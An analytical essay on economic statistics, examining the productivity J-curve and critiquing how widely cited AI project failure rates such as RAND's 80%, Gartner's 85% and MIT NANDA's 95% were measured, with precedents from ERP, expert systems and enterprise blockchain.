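Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the official figures understated growth during the surge, because companies were increasing their software investment so quickly. The understatement from software was largest at the end of the 1990s, at about 1.6 points a year. If the surge had been the upper part of the J, the figures would have overstated growth. The corrections for hardware also became noticeable only in the 1990s, too late to explain what Solow saw in 1987. Unrecorded investment can't explain why growth slowed after 2004 either, since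 correcting for it makes the slowdown bigger.

Companies may still have needed until the late 1990s to reorganise around computers they had bought earlier, which would be a real delay of the kind David described. Showing this would take evidence about the companies, which the J-curve equation doesn't provide.

The results for other countries are also mixed. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to listed companies in five countries from 2006 to 2020. In the United States, official figures understated TFP growth by up to 1.6 points a year, peaking in 2019. In Germany and Britain, the understatement from software stayed below 0.4 points for most of the period, and in France and Japan the method detected almost none. Productivity growth was slow in all five countries in the 2010s, so unrecorded investment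 can't be the general reason for it.

Bounfour and colleagues think that European and Japanese companies largely use software developed in the United States and have been reluctant to reorganise. If so, these companies have avoided the dip but may also miss much of the later gain. The data are rough because the researchers could not observe how much software each company owned, so they estimated it from the company's total assets and the average for its industry.

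### Slow, abandoned and useless

The J-curve theory predicts low productivity now and gains later, so both good and bad figures are consistent with it. Syverson writes that even persistently slow productivity growth would not show that AI has no effect, and that with other technologies, productivity growth may have been understated for well over a decade. He may be right, but someone could defend a useless technology in the same way, by attributing bad figures to continuing investment.

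An example with four firms over four years shows why the problem is hard. The ordering system now lasts two years once it is finished.

| Recorded output | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Finishes after one year | 95 | 108 | 108 | 100 | 411 |
| Finishes after two years | 95 | 95 | 108 | 108 | 406 |
| Abandons after two years | 95 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 390 |

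At the end of year 2, the slow firm and the firm about to abandon its project have the same accounts, and a survey would count both as failures. Yet the slow firm owns an almost finished system that will put it ahead of the firm with no project. The firm that abandons its project has lost ten units of output and owns very little. It may keep some corrected customer records and a few employees who know what not to try next time, which could explain why so many of the successful AI projects in the Stanford study followed an earlier failure. Hershey's ERP system was a slow project, and California's driver-licensing system was an abandoned one.

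The J-curve applies only to firms that are building something useful. Several kinds of evidence can help to identify them before the gains appear.

One sign of unrecorded investment is a company's market value, which should rise if the company is building a valuable asset and investors can tell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose a similar test for whole technologies, in which a technology does not currently qualify as general-purpose if investment in it fails to generate significant unrecorded assets. This makes the theory testable, but only if researchers accept unfavourable results. When Bounfour and colleagues found that investors valued software in France and Japan at less than it had cost, they treated the estimates as anomalies and replaced them with the average for all five countries in the study. Their conclusions did not change when they set the unrecorded investment to zero instead.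 Still, we would expect a value below cost if many software projects had failed.

Optimism is less likely to distort a company's own records. If five workers spend a year building a system, they appear on the payroll, and there should also be records of training hours, new procedures and corrected data. A company that bought licences and changed nothing else has made no complementary investment, so such investment can't explain its poor results. Records of the work don't prove that it was useful, because unsuccessful projects leave records too.

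Recorded spending also limits how much the J-curve can explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that unrecorded investment would need to be about $107 billion a year to account for the slower growth of American GDP from 2010 to 2017. Companies spent an estimated $26 billion to $39 billion on AI in 2016, so each dollar would have had to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment. The researchers considered this plausible for 2017. But AI spending was several times smaller a few years before, so they concluded that unrecorded AI investment was unlikely to explain much of the earlier shortfall.

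If the J-curve explanation is right, companies that adopted the technology first should also recover first. Electrification fits this prediction, since David found larger productivity gains in the industries that had gone furthest with unit drive. The evidence from ERP is weaker, since Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu found no clear delayed gains. Even where early adopters do pull ahead, the reason may be that they were better managed.

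Finally, anyone who expects a delayed gain can name a date for it in advance. A company that had seen no benefits from ERP after six years, more than twice the average wait, had good reason to think it never would. If the expected date is pushed back, the predicted gain should also grow. If a company could earn 10% a year elsewhere, an investment of five units has to bring in 5.5 units after one year to be worthwhile, but about 13 after ten. Someone who keeps postponing the expected benefits without predicting larger ones is gradually conceding that the technology was a bad investment.

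## The AI failure figures and how they were made

A typical ERP installation took 31 months to bring benefits. Project NANDA asked companies about pilots launched since January 2024 and finished its research in June 2025, so even the oldest pilots had started only about 18 months earlier. NANDA did at least ask companies about their own projects. The two other figures quoted most often are 80%, which the research institute RAND repeated from earlier work, and 85%, which began as a forecast.

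### RAND's 80% and Gartner's 85%

Many articles credit RAND with finding that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other technology projects, but RAND did not measure this. The technology news site ITPro attributes the figure to research that RAND cited. RAND's researchers interviewed 65 AI experts about why projects go wrong and identified five main causes. Such interviews can explain failures, but measuring how common failures are also requires counting successes.

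The comparison with other technology is doubtful too. If 80% is twice the usual rate, then 40% of ordinary technology projects fail. That could be right if failure means cancellation, which Standish put at between 15% and 40% in its surveys from 1994 to 2008. But in every Standish survey from 1994 to 2015, challenged and cancelled projects together made up more than 60% of the total, and twice that would exceed 100%. The claim can therefore be true only if failure is defined fairly narrowly for ordinary projects, and the comparison is fair only if the 80% is based on the same definition.

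In a February 2018 press release, Gartner (2018), which sells research and advice to IT managers, predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams in charge. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* identifies this prediction as the probable origin of the many articles claiming that 85% of AI projects fail to deliver.

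A project can produce erroneous outcomes without failing. A bank's lending software may wrongly reject some applicants because of biased data and still make the bank money. Gartner also could not have measured a failure rate at the time, because hardly anyone had finished a project. In the survey it reported in the same press release, 4% of chief information officers had put AI into use and another 46% planned to.

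Gartner also advised companies not to seek direct financial gains from their first AI projects and to expect "at best, lessons" that would help with later ones. A company that followed this advice would count as a failure in any survey that defined success as an effect on profit.

Gartner's own surveys gave much better results than the misquoted forecast. Seven months after the forecast, Gartner's *Survey Finds 70 Percent of AI Projects in Digital Commerce Are Successful* (2018) reported that about 70% of 307 online-commerce organisations called their AI projects very or extremely successful. All 307 were using or piloting AI at the time, so the survey left out any company that had tried AI and given up. In the last year the forecast covered, Gartner (2022) found that on average 54% of AI projects moved from pilot to production.

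Neither survey tests the forecast, since software can be in production and still make biased decisions. Gartner's 2022 result implies that 46% of AI pilots never reached production, while Capgemini put the share at 88% a year later. One year of change can't plausibly explain the 42-point gap, so the two firms probably surveyed different kinds of companies or defined "pilot" differently.

### Four versions of NANDA's 5%

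*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of more than 300 AI initiatives that companies had made public, interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, and survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. It describes its findings as preliminary. The only reviewer it names, Pradyumna Chari, is also one of its four authors.

Press coverage made the sample look bigger than it was. *Fortune*'s first article described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, and Kahn repeated similar numbers. Wiblin writes that dozens of other outlets did the same and that *Fortune* never corrected the figures.

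The number 5% appears in the report with several different meanings:

- 95% of organisations are getting "zero return", which leaves 5% with some return.
- 5% of "integrated AI pilots" are producing millions of dollars in value.
- 5% of custom AI tools for companies reach production.
- 5% of enterprises have AI tools built into their work at scale.

Organisations, pilots and tools are different units, so the four statements could all be true only by coincidence. Only one of them comes with data.

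That data is a chart of how many organisations reached each stage with two kinds of AI, "custom" tools and general chatbots. "Custom" tools are those a company builds or buys for a specific task, such as checking contracts. General chatbots are products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Implemented, as a share of piloted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
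| Custom tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| General chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. For custom tools it gives Wiblin's success rate of one in four. For chatbots it gives 80%, while Challapally and colleagues give about 83%, a difference that rounding could explain. The 95% failure rate counts every organisation without a successful custom tool as a failure, including the 80% that never piloted one. Some of those 80% had successfully introduced a chatbot, because 40% of all organisations had done so and only 20% had piloted a custom tool.

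### How reliable is one in four?

Dividing 5% by 20% makes sense only if both are shares of the same group of organisations. The study's summary suggests they are, describing 60% of organisations evaluating such tools, 20% reaching the pilot stage and 5% reaching production. But the study also reports that sample sizes varied by category. In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, Raynovich (2025) complains that the chart gives no sample sizes and does not explain how one stage relates to the next.

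The figures apparently come from the 52 interviews, which would mean that about ten organisations had piloted a custom tool and two or three had succeeded. Even if NANDA had picked its companies at random, three successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. If the chart also covers the 153 conference respondents, roughly ten of 41 organisations with pilots would have succeeded, and the range would narrow to between 12% and 40%. The sample was not random, so the real uncertainty is greater.

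The other possible reading, that 5% of pilots succeeded, fits the interviews badly. If ten organisations ran one pilot each, 5% would be half a pilot. The reading could still be right if each organisation ran many pilots. NANDA's questionnaire asked how many pilots a company had launched and how many of them it had deployed at scale, so the authors probably have the numbers that would settle the question, but they did not publish them.

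One in four may also be too low, because some of the other pilots had not finished. Large companies took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation, but according to the appendix, NANDA measured returns six months after the pilot. Since the research ended in June 2025, only pilots that finished by December 2024 could have had six months of results. NANDA acknowledges that six months may be too short for complex systems and may understate success. If a third of the organisations with unsuccessful pilots went on to succeed, the rate would rise from 25% to 50%.

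The definition of success is just as unsettled. The text beneath the chart defines it as a "marked and sustained" effect reported by users or executives, while the appendix defines it as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance indicators. A customer-service tool that is in daily use and cuts waiting times by 2% would meet the second definition but probably not the first.

Wiblin considers the first definition an extremely high bar. Its wording is demanding, but the authors relied on what people told them, so an enthusiastic user's remark could be enough to meet it. The definition can also be met by higher productivity without higher profit. Some of the successful 5% may therefore have had no measurable profit-and-loss effect, and the share of organisations with higher profits from custom tools could be below 5%.

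Another passage is hard to reconcile with either 5% or 25%. Challapally and colleagues write that tools developed with outside partners were deployed about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools that companies built themselves. If those two groups covered all the pilots, at least a third would have been deployed. But the table beside this passage labels the same figures as shares of deployments, which would mean two thirds of the deployed tools came from outside suppliers. Just three deployed tools, two bought and one built in-house, would produce those percentages.

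Kahn took the 67% as a success rate and wrote that internal projects succeeded "only one-third as often", which would put their success rate at about 22%. Companies deciding whether to build or buy could easily have seen three versions of this result.

There are also smaller inconsistencies. The number of major sectors is eight in the summary and nine in the main text. The share of AI budgets going to sales and marketing is about 70% in one sentence and about 50% in others. These budget figures come from asking executives how they would divide a hypothetical $100, not from spending records.

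### Werbach's objections and the authors' interests

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, wrote the most careful early criticism in a LinkedIn post. NANDA's website offered a request form instead of the report. He filled it in, received nothing, and eventually found a copy in someone else's post. Werbach (2025), in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, accepts that the chart contains a 5% figure but points out that the figure covers only custom tools. A tool that falls short of a "marked and sustained" effect may still have produced some return, so the chart doesn't support the claim of "zero return".

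Werbach also objected to the report's description of its figures as "directionally accurate". Directional accuracy might be enough for a claim that most projects disappoint, but "95% of organizations are getting zero return" is a precise claim. The interviewers had asked companies whether they had seen a measurable return on investment from any generative AI deployment. If 95% had answered no, Werbach would have expected the report to include that result. He asked NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

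Werbach thought there were good reasons to wonder whether the returns on AI justified the investment, but he did not think NANDA had shown whether they did. He did not argue that AI projects usually succeed.

The authors warn in their appendix about selection bias and differing definitions of success, which answers some of this in advance, but they don't supply the missing data there. When Wiblin recorded his podcast in February 2026, the website still led to the request form. MIT's media relations office had said in December 2025 that MIT investigators had taken part in the work, and that it was unpublished and had not been peer reviewed.

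Critics also suspected a commercial motive, because NANDA works on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. In its report, NANDA concludes that companies fail because their tools do not learn or remember, recommends agents as the solution, and names its own framework among those that will decide which suppliers succeed. It also warns buyers that time is running out to act. According to Wiblin, all four authors were developing or selling this kind of technology and did not disclose a conflict of interest in the report.

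Kahn noted the possible incentive but saw no sign that NANDA had skewed its results. However, the survey data fit the recommendation only loosely. When NANDA asked what kept pilots from growing, respondents ranked unwillingness to adopt new tools first and concern about the quality of the AI's output second. An agent with a better memory might help with the second problem, but staff could refuse to use that too.

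Raynovich's counter-evidence is weaker than his criticism of the chart. He argues that 95% of companies can't be failing if some of the largest are succeeding, and he cites a database kept by his firm, Futuriom, of more than 130 companies that publicly reported gains from AI. But 5% of all large companies is many more than 130, so the database is consistent with a 95% failure rate. Futuriom also collected successes on purpose, as he acknowledges.

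### Personal AI accounts

NANDA's count left out personal AI accounts, which were more widespread than official ones. Workers regularly used personal tools at 90% or more of the companies, but only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription to a large language model.

The accompanying chart also mislabels this 90% as the share of employees who use such tools regularly. It is a share of companies, and a company could qualify with a single user. Elsewhere, the authors put personal use of AI at over 40% of knowledge workers.

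S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) gives a much lower figure for unapproved use by individuals. It includes a separate survey of 589 people from October and November 2024. Of these, 19% used AI tools that their employer had not approved, 26% used stand-alone tools from their employer, 26% used AI inside software they already had, and 42% had no access to AI assistants. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some people used more than one kind of tool. Unapproved use was common, but most people were not doing it or would not admit it in a survey.

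A custom tool sometimes fails because a general one works better. A corporate lawyer told NANDA that her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting because its results were better. The firm's tool would count as a failure even though she had found a better one. If a fifth of a firm's staff each saved two hours in a 40-hour week by using a general tool, the firm would gain 1% of its working time even if none of its AI projects succeeded.

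The same lawyer, however, did not want to rely on ChatGPT for sensitive contracts, because it forgot her clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes. In NANDA's survey, 70% of users preferred AI to a junior colleague for quick tasks such as emails and summaries, but only 10% did for complex projects lasting weeks. People's reports of saving time also do not prove that their companies produced more.

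A manager at a drug company gave NANDA another reason such gains go uncounted. If a tool helped the purchasing team work faster, the company's scientists might get their equipment sooner, but the manager could not show the chief executive any effect on revenue or costs.

### Abandoned proofs of concept

S&P Global's main survey is better documented than NANDA's. Its research division questioned 1,001 people in November and December 2023 and 1,006 in October and November 2024. Respondents whose organisations had AI in production or on trial estimated what percentage of AI proofs of concept (trials to find out whether an idea works) their organisation abandoned before production. The share of organisations that abandoned most of these projects rose from 17% to 42%. In the second survey, the average organisation abandoned 46% of them.

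Journalists also misreported these figures. Lazzaro (2025), in *'AI fatigue' is settling in as companies' proofs of concept increasingly fail*, dates the rise to 2024 and the first months of 2025, a year too late, probably because S&P Global names its surveys after the year following the fieldwork. Kahn wrote that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots, but the 42% is a share of companies, and their projects included older kinds of AI.

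The jump from 17% to 42% may also exaggerate the change, because the figures are the share of companies that abandoned more than half their projects. Suppose 25 out of 100 companies go from abandoning 45% of their projects to abandoning 55%, and the other 75 stay the same. The share of companies above 50% would rise by 25 percentage points, but the average abandonment rate would rise by only 2.5 points. S&P Global reports the average only for the second year, so the true size of the increase is unclear.

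The share of companies using generative AI also rose from 41% to 60% between the two surveys, although respondents in the first had expected only 47%. S&P Global thinks that pressure to deliver quickly led to more failed projects. Newcomers may also have been less skilled than the first adopters, or companies may have become more willing to test doubtful ideas because trials had become cheap. Only some of these explanations are bad news, since a company that spends $50,000 to learn that a $5 million system wouldn't work has spent the money well.

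Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025. It has since forecast that they will cancel more than 40% of projects using AI agents by the end of 2027. A forecast of "at least 30%" would be correct whether the actual rate was 31% or 95%, so forecasts like these provide little information about the rate even when they come true.

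### Why most companies can report gains

The people who gave S&P Global those abandonment figures were mostly positive about AI. Among organisations using generative AI, 76% said it had helped with revenue growth and 74% with managing costs. These shares had fallen from 81% and 79% the year before, by slightly more than chance would normally explain. Most leaders in a 2025 Wharton School survey also reported positive returns.

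Part of the explanation is that a company needs only one success to report a gain. If each pilot has a probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, then the chance that a company with n pilots has at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each pilot has a 10% chance of success, a company that runs ten has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Even if 95% of pilots failed, 64% of companies with 20 pilots each would have at least one success. These percentages are too high because real successes cluster in well-run companies, but project failure rates and company success rates can still both be well above 50%.

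The failure rate depends as much on how large a gain counts as success. About three quarters of S&P Global's respondents saw some benefit to revenue, but 46% said that generative AI had not had a "strong positive impact" on any of seven objectives, including revenue, costs and customer satisfaction. Another 19% reported a strong effect on most of the seven. Boston Consulting Group found a similar spread in its 2025 survey of 1,250 companies. AI produced substantial value at scale for 5% of them and no material value for 60%, with the remaining 35% in between. A journalist could report that survey as a 95% failure rate or as 40% of companies benefiting.

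Unfinished projects account for some of the remaining differences. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in August and September 2025 for its latest report on AI in companies, and 25% said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its pilots into production. A company that had deployed three of its ten pilots, abandoned three and was still running four would fall below Deloitte's 40% threshold, but it would tell S&P Global that it had abandoned only 30%. Anyone who concluded from Deloitte's result that three quarters of companies were mostly failing would be counting unfinished pilots as failures.

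Finally, the answers depend on who is asked. An executive who approved an AI budget has a reason to say it paid off. The employees who have to use the software may disagree, and the finance department may have no record of a gain. NANDA combined the views of executives and users in a single definition, so a company could have qualified based on either group's view alone.

### The figures compared

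Most of the publishers below sell something to companies deciding what to do about AI. This could bias their figures in either direction, because a high failure rate can help sell advice and a high success rate can persuade hesitant clients to start.

| Figure | Source and date | What it counts | Publisher's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% fail | Earlier research cited by RAND | Failed AI projects, usually quoted without a definition | Non-profit research |
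| 85% | Gartner forecast, February 2018 | Projects with "erroneous outcomes" through 2022 | Research and advice |
| 70% succeed | Gartner survey of 307 organisations, 2018 | Organisations that call their AI projects very or extremely successful | Research and advice |
| 54% succeed | Gartner survey, 2022 | Projects that get from pilot to production | Research and advice |
| 88% fail | Capgemini survey, 2023 | Pilots that never reach production | Consulting |
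| At least 30% | Gartner forecast, July 2024 | Generative AI projects abandoned after proof of concept by the end of 2025 | Research and advice |
| 42% | S&P Global survey of 1,006 people, late 2024 | Companies that abandon most AI proofs of concept | Research and data |
| 46% | Same survey | Average share of proofs of concept abandoned | Research and data |
| 95% fail | Challapally and colleagues, 52 interviews and 153 survey responses, January to June 2025 | Organisations without a successful custom tool, including those that never tried one | Infrastructure for AI agents |
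| 75% fail | Calculation from the same chart | Organisations that piloted a custom tool and had not yet succeeded | Infrastructure for AI agents |
| Most succeed | Wharton School survey of leaders, 2025 | Leaders who report positive returns | Business school |
| 25% | Deloitte survey of 3,235 leaders, August and September 2025 | Organisations with at least 40% of pilots in production | Consulting |
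| 60% | Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,250 companies, 2025 | Companies with no material value from AI | Consulting |
| More than 40% | Gartner forecast | AI agent projects cancelled by the end of 2027 | Research and advice |

S&P Global's 46% is the most useful of these figures for judging how often companies give up on AI projects, because it has a large sample, a published question and a clear unit. It still depends on one person's estimate for each organisation, and it measures abandonment, which is weak evidence of whether the surviving projects were worth the investment. NANDA's 95% is among the least useful, because it counts companies that never ran a pilot as failures.

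### Has the failure rate changed?

These figures can't show whether AI projects are getting worse. Reported failure rates rise from 46% of pilots failing to reach production in 2022 to 88% in 2023 and 95% in 2025, but each figure comes from a different publisher with a different sample, and the 95% figure also uses a different standard. Comparing Gartner's 46% from 2022 with S&P Global's 46% from late 2024 would suggest no change. Only a survey that repeats the same question can distinguish a trend from a change of method.

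Only S&P Global's abandonment figures in the table come from a question with published results for two years. The share of companies abandoning most of their proofs of concept rose by 25 points, far more than the margin of error of about three points for each survey, so the increase is real. But the figures do not show that the same companies got worse, because many organisations had only just begun to use AI by the second survey. Researchers would have to follow the same companies from year to year to separate the results of new users from those of experienced ones.

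S&P Global has since carried out a third survey. In *Agentic AI Use Cases*, Hanselman and Johnston (2026) report that many projects were stuck in limited deployment and that companies struggled to measure returns consistently, although respondents thought most projects were delivering value. Stalled projects make the abandonment rate harder to interpret. If managers keep weak projects running on a small scale instead of cancelling them, fewer companies will report abandoning projects, even if no more projects succeed.

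## How much an early failure rate can predict

Suppose a survey did follow the same companies from year to year, used one definition of failure, and found that 95% of AI projects never raise profits. A forecaster would still need to know how much the other 5% earn, what companies do after a project fails, and how often technologies with similar early failure rates have later become important. The three examples below cover these questions in order, using invented numbers.

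### Illustration 1: skewed returns

Companies can make or lose money with a 95% failure rate, depending on how much their successful projects return. Suppose they run 100 projects that cost one unit each, and 95 return nothing. If the other five return 40 units each, the companies get back 200 units and double their money. If those five return only 10 units each, the companies get back 50 and lose half their money.

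If 95% of projects fail and return nothing, and all projects cost the same, they break even overall when each success returns 20 times its cost (1 ÷ 0.05). An accurate failure rate is therefore useful because it shows how large the successes must be. At 95%, a success that returns five times its cost recovers only a quarter of the money spent on it and the 19 failures.

A survey will measure the failure rate much better than the return. Someone who picks 20 of the 100 projects at random has a 32% chance of missing all five successes and concluding that the companies wasted everything. If each success returns 40 times its cost, a sample with one success would show the companies doubling their money, and a sample with two would show them quadrupling it. Across these three samples, the failure rate ranges only from 90% to 100%.

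Companies also lose less when they find out early that a project won't work. Suppose they run 100 pilots that cost 0.1 units each and reliably reveal which five projects will succeed, and finishing a project costs another 0.9. The companies then spend 10 on pilots and 4.5 on finishing the five good projects. Even if each success returns only 10, they get back more than three times what they spent. Real pilots are less reliable, but a 95% failure rate among cheap pilots is still much less worrying than the same rate among $15 million ERP installations.

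### Illustration 2: repeated attempts

If a company's attempts to deploy AI are independent, a high failure rate would only delay success. With a 5% chance of success on each attempt, for example, the company would have about a 51% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁴) and a 92% chance in 50.

Real attempts are not independent. A company may learn from a failure and have a better chance the next time, or the cause of the failure, such as a task the software can't do, may still be there. Suppose half of all companies have a 10% chance on each attempt and the other half have no chance at all. The average chance is still 5%, but only 39% of companies succeed within 14 attempts, and the share can never exceed 50%. A company that has already failed 14 times is probably one of those with no chance, so its estimated chance of succeeding on the 15th attempt is under 2%.

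*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined repeated attempts in three fields: applications for American medical research grants, start-ups backed by venture capital, and attacks by terrorist organisations. If success were pure luck, runs of failures would become exponentially rarer as they got longer, and learning should make long runs rarer still. The researchers found more long runs than either luck or learning would predict.

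People and groups that eventually succeeded had failed about as many times as those that never did, and their first attempts were no better. Those that went on to succeed soon began taking less and less time between attempts, and their second attempts were better than their first, although the evidence of improvement is weak for grants. The others showed no significant improvement.

To explain this, Yin and colleagues model each attempt as a set of parts, such as the budget and the data plan in a grant application. For each part, the applicant either writes a new version or reuses the best of the last few. In the model, applicants who look back at too few earlier versions keep throwing away good parts and stagnate, while those who look back a little further improve steadily. The applicants who stagnate also do more rewriting than those who improve.

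The study did not cover corporate software, but the model suggests that a company could go wrong by replacing its supplier, data and team after every failed pilot. It also suggests that the number of past failures is a poor guide to whether a company will succeed, and that improvement from the first attempt to the second would be a better one.

### Illustration 3: Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts by giving a new technology a 20% chance of being transformative, meaning that it will eventually have a large effect on the economy. Suppose also that 90% of transformative technologies have high early failure rates, and so do 95% of the others. After learning that the technology has a high failure rate, the forecaster should believe:

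probability of transformative = (0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.18 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 19%

In a group of 100 technologies, 20 would be transformative, and 18 of those would have high failure rates. Of the other 80, 76 would also have high failure rates. The new technology is one of the 94 with high failure rates, of which 18 are transformative.

The high failure rate lowers the forecast by only one percentage point, from 20% to 19%. A low rate would have changed it much more, raising it to 33%, because two of the six technologies with low failure rates are transformative.

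The forecast depends heavily on the 90% and 95% figures. If only half of transformative technologies had high early failure rates, the forecast would fall to 12%, and early failure would be some evidence against transformation. Failure would be a *good* sign only if the first percentage were higher than the second.

Software projects are a real case in which the two percentages are close. In 2017 Deloitte analysed blockchain projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish their code. (A blockchain is a record of transactions that many parties hold copies of and none can easily alter.) Only 8% of the projects were active, meaning they had been updated in the previous six months. But about 90% of all GitHub projects go idle, so a forecaster who knew only that 92% of a technology's projects were inactive could hardly tell whether the technology was blockchain or something else.

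If ERP counts as transformative, it can help estimate the first percentage, but not the second. To estimate the second, we need data on technologies whose early projects often failed and whose economic effect stayed small.

### Expert systems in the 1980s

An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. For example, a programmer might interview a loan officer and code a few hundred rules for judging applicants. Expert systems were one of the first commercial forms of AI, and companies began selling tools for building them in the early 1980s.

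Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used a telephone survey to follow up commercial systems catalogued in 1987. By 1992 companies had abandoned most of them or let them fall into disuse, while about a third were thriving. This failure rate of roughly two thirds is lower than most figures quoted for ERP, although the standard for failure is different. Yet the market reached only about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had expected, and many suppliers failed or had to reorganise.

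Sales of tools can understate a technology's value, because users may gain far more than they pay. Software Memories' *AI memories*, written by someone who worked with the AI suppliers of the time, describes a 1984 conference at which a man from United Airlines said that a flight-pricing system built in-house was earning the airline over $100 million a year. The writer wondered if the man had misspoken. But even 40 such systems, at $100 million each, would have added only $4 billion a year, less than 0.1% of American output around 1990.

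The two sources disagree about why expert systems did not last. Gill found that most of the abandoned systems had not missed their technical or economic targets. The main causes were managerial: users did not accept the system, the developers left, nobody planned for maintenance, or the company's priorities changed. Software Memories blames the technology. Large rule sets were hard to debug and maintain, the systems could not learn from data, and the method assumed that experts already had the necessary rules in their heads.

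The explanations are more closely related than they seem. A reader's comment on the same site describes XCON, a system that the computer maker DEC used to check that customers' orders contained all the right parts. When its developer added new rules, the program often went into an endless loop, and somebody had to spend hours finding the cause. XCON was useful anyway, and DEC set up a sizeable group to build more such systems. But a company with such a system depends heavily on the people who built it. When they leave, a survey will record a failure to retain staff, although better technology would have made their departure less serious.

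### Enterprise blockchain

Companies hoped that blockchains would replace paper in dealings between firms that do not fully trust each other. In 2016 Barclays issued the first blockchain-based letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay an exporter once the shipping documents are in order. Using a blockchain cut a process of up to 20 days to less than four hours, according to Wass (2022). Banks, insurers and shipping companies formed consortia to build shared systems, and Deloitte reports that the number of active blockchain consortia soon rose from 28 in 2017 to more than 60. In 2018 the World Trade Organization forecast that blockchain would add $3 trillion to international trade by 2030.

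In *Comparing Successful DLT Consortia*, Putz and Pernul found 35 consortia at various stages and selected nine well-documented ones that they considered successful. (DLT, or distributed ledger technology, includes blockchain.) A successful consortium had to have been running for at least six months, with at least seven members operating their own part of the network. They reasoned that members getting no value would have begun leaving to save money.

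They published in 2022. By the end of 2023, at least four of the nine had closed or announced that they would.

| Consortium | Business | Launched | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| we.trade | Trade finance | October 2018 | Announced May 2022 |
| TradeLens | Shipping documents | December 2018 | Announced November 2022 |
| B3i | Reinsurance | July 2019 | Insolvent July 2022 |
| Contour | Letters of credit | October 2020 | Announced November 2023, then sold |

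Each lasted between three and four years after launch and would have passed a six-month test, so an early success rate can mislead as badly as an early failure rate.

Most of the people involved did not blame the software. When B3i closed, the finance chief of Swiss Re, one of its original investors, told Insurance Journal (2022) that demand had not justified more investment. *Maersk, IBM Discontinue Shipping Blockchain Platform* (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2022) reports that Maersk, the shipping company behind TradeLens, said it had built "a viable platform" but that the industry had not collaborated as fully as the platform needed. Analysts cited by The Maritime Executive said other firms were sceptical of a product that a competitor partly owned.

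Contour is the most instructive case because it worked. Wragg writes in *Trade’s blockchain proponents face reality check as hype fades* that Contour cut the processing time for letters of credit from between five and ten days to under 24 hours. Its chief executive told DigFin in *Digitizing trade finance in the post-Contour world* (2024) that customers loved it. But the network was of little use to anyone unless nearly everyone joined, including small local banks in countries such as Vietnam. One founding bank took more than two years to start using it. In 2023 the shareholding banks refused to put in more money, and the chief executive approached 170 other investors without success.

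In other projects the technology did fall short. The Australian stock exchange spent years building a blockchain-based replacement for its settlement system, which records who owns which shares after a trade. In November 2022 the exchange announced that it was pausing the project and writing off between A$245 million and A$255 million (ASX, 2022). An outside review estimated that the software was only 63% complete. PostTrade 360° reports that the review traced the design's problems to processing delays, difficulty handling many operations at once or in batches, and other technical constraints. The exchange also admitted to faults in how it had governed the project.

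It is too soon to be sure that blockchain's effect on business will stay small. The World Trade Organization's forecast runs to 2030, and factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity. Wragg also notes that blockchain has arguably succeeded at moving money, as with cryptocurrencies. But some of the companies with the most experience using blockchain in trade have abandoned it. MonetaGo, which helps banks detect fraud, ran its service on a blockchain for four years before moving to ordinary cloud computing because blockchain was too slow and expensive at global volumes.

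### Which precedents people remember

People who want to reassure a discouraged company usually mention ERP or the internet, which come to mind because both are now widely used despite many early failures. Few office workers in 2026 have ever used an expert system, so they are unlikely to suggest one as a precedent. The technologies people still use include many that recovered from early failures and almost none that did not.

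But ERP and the internet provide no evidence about how often technologies that stay marginal have high failure rates. Someone who reasons from these two examples alone may unconsciously assume that they rarely do, and so see failure as a promising sign. Expert systems and enterprise blockchain are enough to refute that assumption. However, we can't get the 95% in the formula from them, because they were chosen for having disappointed. Using only those two examples would bias the lesson in the opposite direction.

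People inside a failing technology also use the argument from precedent. In 2022 David Sutter, the chief product officer of a blockchain trade network called Marco Polo, told Wragg that electric cars had first appeared before the market was ready and Tesla had succeeded half a century later. He was certain that someone would eventually digitise trade. Marco Polo had closed by November 2023. Sutter may yet be right about trade as a whole, but the comparison did not help anyone predict what would happen to his network.

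A fair test would start with a list of technologies made before anyone knew how they would turn out. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) come close in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* They studied the 21 technologies from Gartner's yearly charts of technology hype since 1995 that they could also identify in job advertisements. Six of these, including machine learning (software that finds patterns in data), often appeared in the same advertisements, so the researchers treated them as one cluster. They considered this cluster relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology and could not rule out cloud computing, robotics or telecommunications. They thought most of the others, including blockchain and 3D printing, were unlikely to become one in their current form.

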